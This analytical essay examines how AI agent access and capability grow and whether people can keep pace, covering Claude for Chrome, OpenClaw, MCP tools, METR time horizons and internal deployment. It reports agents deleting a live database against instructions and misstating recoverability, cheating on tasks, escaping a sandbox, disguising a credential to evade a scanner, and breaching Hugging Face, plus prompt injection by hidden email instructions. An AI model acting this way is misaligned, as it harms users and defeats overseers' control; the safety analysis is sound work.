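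A narrow token, which might let its holder read one folder or pay up to $300 but do nothing else, takes less work to set up if the service already offers the right one. When the service doesn't, as with relabeling in Gmail, a programmer has to build the restriction. Later, each new kind of task fails until someone grants another permission, and to the user the product looks broken. A developer who wants happy customers will be tempted to request every permission at the start.

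Short-lived credentials, which expire after a set time such as an hour or at the end of a task, protect well against a thief who copies one but less well against the agent itself. If the landlord's assistant sorts mail around the clock on one-hour credentials, she must renew them 24 times a day or let software do it. With automatic renewal, a misbehaving agent always has a valid credential. The Frontier Model Forum sees the same difficulty with permissions that end after each task, since much of an agent's value comes from recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day.

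Setting up separate, limited access for an agent takes work immediately, but the benefit appears only if something goes wrong. A product that takes one click to set up will usually win customers from one that takes an afternoon, so I expect competition to favor letting agents use the buyer's own accounts and permissions wherever the buyer sets up the agent alone. Large companies have security departments that can insist on the longer setup.

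### From a thousand testers to every paid plan

Claude for Chrome worked inside the user's own browser, which was convenient because the user was already logged in to their accounts. To offset the risk, Anthropic ran a small pilot with restrictions. Users could allow or block individual sites, Claude asked before taking high-risk actions, and it couldn't use financial sites at all.

In the first tests, which covered 123 cases, attackers succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defenses and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. However, those tests used an experimental autonomous mode, and the default settings asked for approval more often. In November, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers and said that improved resistance to attacks had contributed to the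 decision.

The beta reached every paid plan in December. In 2026 Anthropic ended the beta and made automatic approval the default, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. By then no attack in the original test succeeded against the newest models, so the test was too easy. In a harder test with attacks from professional security testers, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with all safeguards running, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

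Staged release worked here roughly as its supporters hope. Anthropic found a serious weakness while few people were exposed to it, and waited for better results before expanding access. It did so in November 2025, based on its defenses against the attacks it knew about. The harder test shows how little those earlier results had established, since the newer attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available that month.

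A lower failure rate can still mean more harm if many more people use the agent. If each of 1,000 pilot users had met one attack at a success rate of 11.2%, about 112 attacks would have succeeded. If a million users each met one at a success rate of 0.3%, about 3,000 would succeed. Each of those users also gives the agent access to a whole browser. Anthropic was much more gradual in adding users than in expanding how much of each user's life the agent could reach.

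### Full access for anyone who wants it

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of the agent OpenClaw in November 2025. It is free, runs on the user's own computer, works with models from several companies and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that people were using it to send emails, summarize their inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights. One early user, quoted by United Nations University, said it "does everything a person could do with that Mac mini."

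OpenClaw's *Security* describes the default settings as conservative. On a normal installation, the program accepts connections only from the same computer, and most chat channels give an unknown sender a pairing code instead of acting on the message. But the project's documentation also says that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the computer without prompts, because OpenClaw is designed for a single trusted owner. The connection and pairing rules limit who can give the agent orders but do very little to limit what it can access.

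An agent can do things its owner did not intend when it reads something a stranger wrote. ADM+S, an Australian research center that studies automated decision-making, described how the researcher Matvey Kukuy sent an OpenClaw agent an email with hidden instructions, which the agent followed immediately. Agents can also surprise their owners without an attacker. One student told his agent to explore what it could do and connect to sites for agents. He later found that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches.

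These incidents were public and mostly minor, as the argument from small opportunities requires. The response was uneven. Steinberger added security features, and in March 2026 the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies and banks. Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments announced support for businesses built around it. Version 2.0, released in August after seven months of warnings from security researchers, made OpenClaw easier to install but still left the sandbox off.

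### Did open-source agents set the pace?

Auto-GPT can't have prompted OpenAI's plugins, because it came after them, although OpenAI's announcement mentioned that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. OpenClaw can't have prompted Anthropic's Chrome pilot either, because the pilot began three months before OpenClaw existed. Anthropic said that competing browser agents from other companies were already appearing and that this made its safety work "especially urgent." It responded by starting a limited test.

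There is better evidence that independent programmers were the first to give agents new kinds of access. Someone published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar on December 5, 2024, ten days after Anthropic announced the protocol. Anthropic added a ready-made Google Calendar tool in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August (Stein 2026, *How are AI agents used?*). A company tracking downloads of unofficial servers would have known what its customers wanted to connect months before it released its own tool.

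OpenClaw probably did more than this. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, and by early March OpenClaw had about 247,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest among programmers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing its own desktop software based on OpenClaw. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which can work across connected apps and start tasks on a schedule or when something changes.

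That sequence could mean that free agents showed large companies how many people wanted an always-on assistant. It could also mean that the companies were already moving toward one, since ChatGPT agent could repeat tasks on a schedule in July 2025. I suspect OpenClaw led companies to release such products months earlier but had little effect on their safeguards. ChatGPT Work still asks for approval before important actions, and OpenAI still released it to users on some plans before others.

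Open-source agents affect whether autonomy grows gradually, even if they didn't push any company to move faster. Anyone who finds a company's limits annoying can install an agent without them, often one that runs the same company's model. The users most exposed to harm are then those who didn't wait for the company to loosen its limits.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent ran a command anyway that wiped the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he later did.

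The instruction not to change anything was only text in a conversation, so the agent's credentials still worked on the live database, just as the landlord's payment token still worked above $300. Stein says of such accidents in general that agents could do irreversible damage because they had the tools to do it. A model's mistakes cause harm only through the tools it has.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced within days that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that agents could experiment on a copy. Replit also worked on a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing anything. Neither change relied on the model following instructions more reliably.

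The argument from small opportunities held up well in this case. The harm was modest, the owner noticed at once, and the company changed the access rule quickly, so *D* was measured in days. The deletion was easy to notice because it left the database empty, whereas a quiet copy of the same records might have been overlooked. The new rule also applied only at Replit, so every other company whose agents could write to live data had to learn about the risk from the news or from its own accident.

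### What the published tools can do

Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyze it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human checkers agreed with the sorting 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over those 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. The growth came mainly from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose tools are hard to restrict because a single permission covers so many actions. Nobody can list everything an agent might do with a browser, while the worst case for a tool that transfers one cryptocurrency is obvious.

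Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records. Each download counted as one use of every tool on the server, so a server that mostly reads files but can also edit them added to both the reading and action totals. A download also doesn't show whether anyone ran the tool or had to approve its actions. Software development made up 90% of server downloads, and an "action" there is often an edit that a programmer can undo. Only 36% of the published tools were for action, so the shift was in what people downloaded more than in what was available.

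Still, the direction is hard to dispute, and monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their code rose from 6% to 62%. If agents can write connectors for other agents, the growth of their access no longer depends on how fast people can program.

Payments are the clearest example of a high-stakes use. The number of public servers with payment tools rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. This increase of about 34-fold was roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in the total number of tools. Stein also found a trend toward tools for cryptocurrency, where mistaken transfers often cannot be reversed.

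The large companies moved more slowly on payments. Operator left payment details to the user, and ChatGPT agent asked before buying anything and refused bank transfers. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. The feature opened to free users and subscribers at the same time, so it reached many people, but it extended ChatGPT's access only slightly because it covered one kind of payment and buyers saw the price and confirmed each order.

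### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and rated their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Ordinary chat assistants ranged from level 1 to level 3. Browser agents reached levels 4 and 5, and some gave the user no easy way to step in once a task had started. Business agents were often at levels 1 or 2 while people were designing them but ran at levels 3 to 5 after deployment, when a new email or a changed record could trigger them with nobody present.

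Twenty of the 30 agents had documented ways to pause or stop them. For four agents that ran autonomously, including ones from IBM and HubSpot, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once, which a manager will hesitate to do when only one is behaving oddly.

Of the 240 entries about safety, 135 were blank because the researchers found no public information. Only four agents had safety reports about the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, and 23 had no information on testing by outsiders. A company with blank entries may still have done safety work, because Staufer and colleagues used public documents and didn't test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments. But customers and rivals lack the same information, so they can't easily reward a company for being careful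 or tell when one has skipped a step.

Websites often can't tell that a visitor is an agent. Seven of the 30 agents published stable details that let a site recognize them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests cryptographically, which let sites confirm where they came from. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant. If a bank accepts that view, it can't give an agent a lower spending limit than its owner, because it can't tell which of them has logged in.

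## What happens when a new model takes over existing permissions

People grant access to a product, and the product keeps that access when its developer swaps in a new model. A landlord's AI repairs agent, for example, might have access to her mailbox and calendar, a token for her bank account and a $300 spending limit. When the developer moves the agent to a stronger model, its access and spending limit stay the same. She may learn of the change from a release note or not at all, and every other customer gets the new model on the same day.

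Her exposure still rises. Suppose emptying her bank account takes 20 steps, such as finding the bank's messages, resetting a password and hiding the confirmation email. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes all 20 about 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes them 67% of the time. Sorting a repair request takes perhaps three steps, so the same improvement raises success only from 73% to 94%, which she would notice as the assistant making fewer mistakes.

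Claude Code users loosened their controls on different days, and session lengths grew smoothly across model releases. But this gradual change in habits doesn't help when a new model takes over existing permissions, because exposure rises even if the owner never gives the agent more work.

Companies that build on a developer's models can often stay on an older version until the developer retires it. But few have much reason to wait, because the new model is usually better at the job and a rival's product may be using it within hours.

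### Measuring the size of a step

The best-known measure of how much a model can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

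*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *b*, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Success falls off slowly for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours at 50% success but only 70 minutes at 80%. A buyer who wants dependable work will look at the 80% figure. The worst case depends more on the 50% figure, because if thousands of copies tried something harmful, half of them succeeding would be a disaster.

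A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Most of the tasks are software work with clear criteria for success, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These are METR's estimates for some later models, as it first published them:

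| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 6 hours to 98 hours |

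In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 to the 12 hours given above. The corrected estimate is still about five times the one for GPT-5, which came out six months before Opus 4.6. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

The intervals widen down the table because METR was running out of hard tasks. If a model completes nearly everything in the test, METR can't tell from the data whether its horizon is 20 hours or 80. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had not published estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. As of September, the latest point in Poleg's chart of METR's series, in *The Task Horizon*, was still from April.

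That weakens the second condition for a gradual ramp, that people observe each step. Anyone can see that a developer has released a new model, but by mid-2026 the most widely used public measure could no longer show how much more the new model could do with the same access.

### Was Mythos a jump?

Other measures did cover Mythos, including Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 16 points a year. They rose by roughly eight points between Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, which is half a year's usual progress in two months. Anthropic also reported that Mythos completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

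The estimated acceleration depends on where one places the bend in the trend line. Growth became 1.86 times as fast if the bend is at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as fast if it is at Opus 4.6, though the second estimate is based on very few models. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI.

Later models suggest that Mythos's gain was partly a one-time jump. In November, dprkay (2026) replotted Anthropic's scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and suggested that they jumped substantially at Mythos and then rose moderately faster than before, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This is one person's fit to a few data points, but it seems more plausible than either a pure jump or a smooth curve.

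At tenfold growth a year, half a year of progress multiplies the time horizon by about three. A threefold increase is uncomfortable, but much closer to a doubling under gradual growth than to a hundredfold leap. Most customers didn't get that increase in April, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced for general use nine days later, was on the old trend line, so agents that moved to it from Opus 4.6 under standing permissions got an ordinary increase.

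### Less time between steps

Ordinary steps may be arriving faster, which is the stronger reason to worry. METR staff examined research at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the results, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models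 lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met it, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

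In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, working from the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

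A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost as OpenAI, but later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting tasks right. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that this was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and was about the same size. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025.

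OpenAI's data raise the same difficulty. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. The unseen text was OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

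gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that the bend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years before that, so several delayed improvements may have arrived together. This would make the sevenfold figure a poor forecast, but customers would still have received two years of pretraining research in a few months. A developer that falls behind and then catches up produces larger steps than one that progresses steadily.

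Loss is also an incomplete guide to exposure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and noted that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. An agent could therefore become much more capable while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously did in two. For someone whose agent runs on them, the cause of this speedup matters less for 2026 than for 2027. If the main cause is AI assistance with research, the steps in capability will probably keep getting closer together. If it is a delayed one-time boost, they would stay roughly as far apart as they are now.

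The number of agents is growing as well. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents on all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. It expects that growth to slow. Capacity only limits how many agents can run, and much of it may be used for other purposes. Running more copies of a model also won't complete a task that none of them can do. But all copies share the model's flaws, so 4.6 times as many copies could do the same damage in 4.6 times as many mailboxes. If the number of supervisors stayed the same, each would have 4.6 times as many agents to watch.

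### A clean record and a different model

Suppose the landlord has watched her agent for a year and found nothing wrong. If a new model then takes over the agent's permissions, her evidence is about the old model, so it helps her only if the new one resembles it. That resemblance is the fourth condition for a gradual ramp.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how much models can differ. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing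 a report.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A company that moved an agent from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon would have cut its rate of cheating on these tasks by almost seven eighths without changing any permissions, so the old model's record would have been a very poor guide to the new one. Moving from GPT-6.2 Astra to Grok 4.7 would have multiplied the rate by more than 60. Competition makes such moves common, since some agents, including OpenClaw, let their owners choose among several companies' models, and a price cut is reason enough to switch.

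With only 25 scenarios, Gray Swan's choice of scenarios may explain a gap of a few percentage points, but a gap between 8% and 63% is much harder to explain that way. The two Google models also belong to different generations and probably to different price classes, so this isn't strictly a before-and-after comparison.

The table also gives some support to the opposite view. A developer's successive models share training methods, data and staff, so one would expect them to share habits. The two OpenAI models cheated at similar rates, the two Anthropic models cheated at the same rate, and those two companies hold the seven lowest places in the test. A landlord who stays with one careful developer may be able to apply much of what she has learned to its next model. Google's results weaken this argument, because Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, although Gray Swan's reports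 on them are dated only six days apart.

Developers also test each model before release, so nobody has to rely on the previous model's record alone. But those tests have become harder to trust. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only during that test. This could also make some models with low scores in Gray Swan's tracker look better than they are, though nobody has shown that it does.

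Outside reviewers don't always accept a developer's case either. In 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it thought Anthropic's report didn't contain enough evidence to show this. METR judged the risk to be very low partly because of its own tests and what had happened since the release. For the next model, people would again have to wait for evidence of that kind.

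### Small releases and the time to learn

Competition encourages developers to release each improvement as soon as it is ready, because a company that saves up a year of progress will look outdated for most of that year. Frequent releases should make each step smaller, but they also shorten *T*, the interval between steps, possibly to less than *D*, the time people need to detect a problem and respond.

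Suppose exposure doubles every four months. The effective step is a new model's exposure divided by the largest exposure people already understand.

| Time between releases | Exposure after a release ÷ exposure before | Effective step, *D* = 4 months | Effective step, *D* = 8 months | Effective step, *D* = 4 months, progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
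| 2 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

When people need four months to respond, as in the second column of results, releasing every four months instead of every year reduces the step from eightfold to twofold. Releasing more often than that doesn't reduce the effective step further, because people approve each small step before they have learned from the last few. Once releases come faster than people can respond, the effective step depends only on how much exposure grows during *D*, the time they need to respond. Doubling the pace of progress then does as much harm as doubling *D*.

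The table omits one advantage of small releases. When an agent starts misbehaving after a minor update, engineers have fewer changes to search through and can go back to a version from last month, which shortens *D*. This is probably the best argument for frequent releases, provided someone notices the misbehavior.

However, frequent small releases require more testing, because a thorough test takes about as long for a minor update as for a major one. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and it often publishes the result much later. It added Google's Gemini 3 Pro to its list in February 2026, eleven weeks after the model's release. If four developers each released a model every month, METR would need between one and two years to measure one year's 48 models one at a time.

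Evaluators will skip some models, as METR already does, and developers will be tempted to reuse old results. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Reusing an assessment is reasonable for a model that barely differs from the last one, but small changes compound. Twelve monthly updates, each 1.2 times the one before, reach about nine times the starting level in a year. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor might never find one different enough to need a new assessment.

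## Unreleased models at work inside AI companies

By the time customers get a new model, its developer has often been using it for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Both examples come from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report on internal deployment. A new model therefore tends to increase exposure first inside the company that made it, where customers can't observe it.

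### Why the developer goes first

An AI company may itself benefit most from a model that can do AI research. Researchers are its scarcest and most expensive staff, and a model that does part of their work helps it build the next model sooner. Stix and colleagues expect this to produce a winner-takes-all race, in which the leading company can use its advantage to get further ahead. They also expect companies to start holding back their best models, because a rival can't use or study a model that isn't for sale. Income from customers might become small compared with the value of speeding up the company's own research.

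The more a model speeds up research, the more research a company loses by checking the model before using it internally. If the model makes research *s* times as fast, the company loses *s* − 1 months of research at the old speed for each month of checks. That is about a week if *s* is 1.25, and two months if *s* is 3. The company is therefore under the most pressure to skip the checks when the model is most capable, which is also when a missed problem could do the most harm.

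Models used internally also don't have to meet most of the conditions for a public release. A public model has to refuse dangerous requests, withstand manipulation by strangers and satisfy business customers. Employees can manage without much of this, and researchers sometimes work with versions that never refuse anything. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so Stix and colleagues think there may be pressure to weaken them inside the company, where a failure also does less damage to its reputation.

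Caution is another reason for AI companies to use a new model internally first. Employees are few, so internal deployment is a small step in number of users. They also know the model is new and can report problems directly to the people who built it. The companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave agents to their own staff first for much the same reason.

It may be a very large step in access, though. A landlord's agent can reach one bank account, while an agent at an AI company could have access to thousands of computers, the code that trains its successor, the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and perhaps the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues had no public evidence in 2025 of what internal agents could reach, but they pointed out that an agent doing AI research would need several of these at once.

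Holding models back also makes the increases the public sees larger. If each new model doubles exposure, a company that keeps three models internal and releases the fourth gives customers a sixteenfold increase in a day, instead of four separate doublings. The company has experience with the three unreleased models, but customers, regulators and outside researchers do not.

So far the gap between internal and released models seems modest, at least at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses Model 2, the company's most capable model in July 2026, which it used only internally. Model 2 was slightly more capable than Claude Mythos 5 overall, though worse in some areas. Competition for customers is probably the main reason the gap isn't larger, since a company that stops selling its best work gives rivals time to win its customers.

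### Checks before internal use

In 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. AI companies' own documents from 2026 describe quite a lot of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, describes the review a model goes through before internal deployment, monitoring of internal use after the fact, reviews of code changes, sandboxes, and classifiers that can block an action before it happens.

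Although Anthropic has millions of customers, it considers catastrophic harm from their use of its models less likely than from its own use. This supports the idea that access matters more than the number of users. Anthropic bases its case for low risk partly on its experience with earlier models, which relies on the fourth condition for a gradual ramp, that the next system resembles the last. The same report lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

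OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before a model is used internally, and the evaluation can block that use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, adds that the company monitors everything Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI introduced many of these measures after the incidents described below.

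Both companies could relax these checks. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, complained in October that a compliance framework Anthropic had written to supplement its main safety policy had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows which checks work, but it would also make it easier for a company to cut a review short when a rival is close to a release.

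### A model that kept trying

In spring 2026 OpenAI had a new model that could work alone for very long periods. It disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, and the model behaved in ways the company's earlier tests had not revealed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier, while a model OpenAI had not released often looked for a way around it. In one evaluation, its instructions were to post results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's rules asked for them to be posted publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already copied the method,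 and a later entry by a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, built on it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it from using a credential, it disguised the credential and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner. Checking actions one at a time is weak against this, because each action can look acceptable even when the sequence does not.

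OpenAI paused access to the model. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

This is close to what supporters of a gradual ramp hope for. Few people had the model, someone noticed the misbehavior, and OpenAI acted before giving more people access. The case also shows that the fourth condition can fail without any large change in the tasks people give the model. The new model was more persistent, and that was enough to make earlier models' good behavior when a sandbox blocked them a poor guide to its own.

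There is less evidence that the repair worked. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, but OpenAI gave no rates. It judged the missed actions to be low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines, and failed. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, which did nothing only because it timed out. Both did little harm, but they look worse when exposure is judged by what could have happened. The post also gives no dates for the first failure or the pause, so outsiders can't work out how long OpenAI took to respond.

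OpenAI published this account on July 20 and said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its security staff were discovering that agents in its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into another company.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

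Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. When agents could not solve their task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and some looked on other companies' systems.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

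The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its public summary.

| Date in 2026 | What agents gained | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Internet access that OpenAI had not intended | Around this time, one team noticed agents using the message board and the internet |
| June 26 | Administrator access to an internal server that supplied software | A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
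| July 4–7 | Nothing new, but their activity crashed the server | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Internet access again | No response |
| July 11–13 | Control of programs on 41 Hugging Face servers, production credentials and four private code repositories | No response |
| July 19 | Administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, and staff began stopping the tests |
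| July 20 | Nothing new | Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The interval between steps, *T*, shrank from 31 days to 12 and then to three. The time to detect the problem and respond to it, *D*, was 54 days from the first internet access, and the agents took four more steps in that time.

### Seen, but not by the right people

A team saw signs of the problem at about the time it began, so most of those 54 days passed after detection. *D* includes every step from the first sign to an effective response. Someone must notice the problem, tell a person with the authority to act, persuade that person that it matters, and fix the cause. OpenAI was slow at the steps after noticing.

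The observation in late May was not passed on. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. In June, the news did reach people who could have recommended stopping the test. They traced the alert to agents using a message board and a shared server to move around the network, but they let the test continue. Had they known about May, they would have seen the June activity as the second month of a pattern rather than as one odd test.

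The July 5 response was what the first section calls a patch rather than a repair. Staff acted energetically but closed only the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.

The second condition for a gradual ramp is that people observe each step, and those people must be the ones who decide on the next step. Suppose an employee in the rental office sees the repairs agent emailing strangers in May, thinks it odd and tells nobody. When the landlord raises the agent's spending limit in June, she doesn't know about the emails, so the employee's observation has no effect on her decision.

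This is harder inside an AI company than in an office with two people. Different teams may be running hundreds of tests at once on several models. Agents in training constantly do strange things, most of them harmless. If a team reported every one to senior staff, they would soon stop reading its reports.

### How fast a response would have to be

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond to an alert and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

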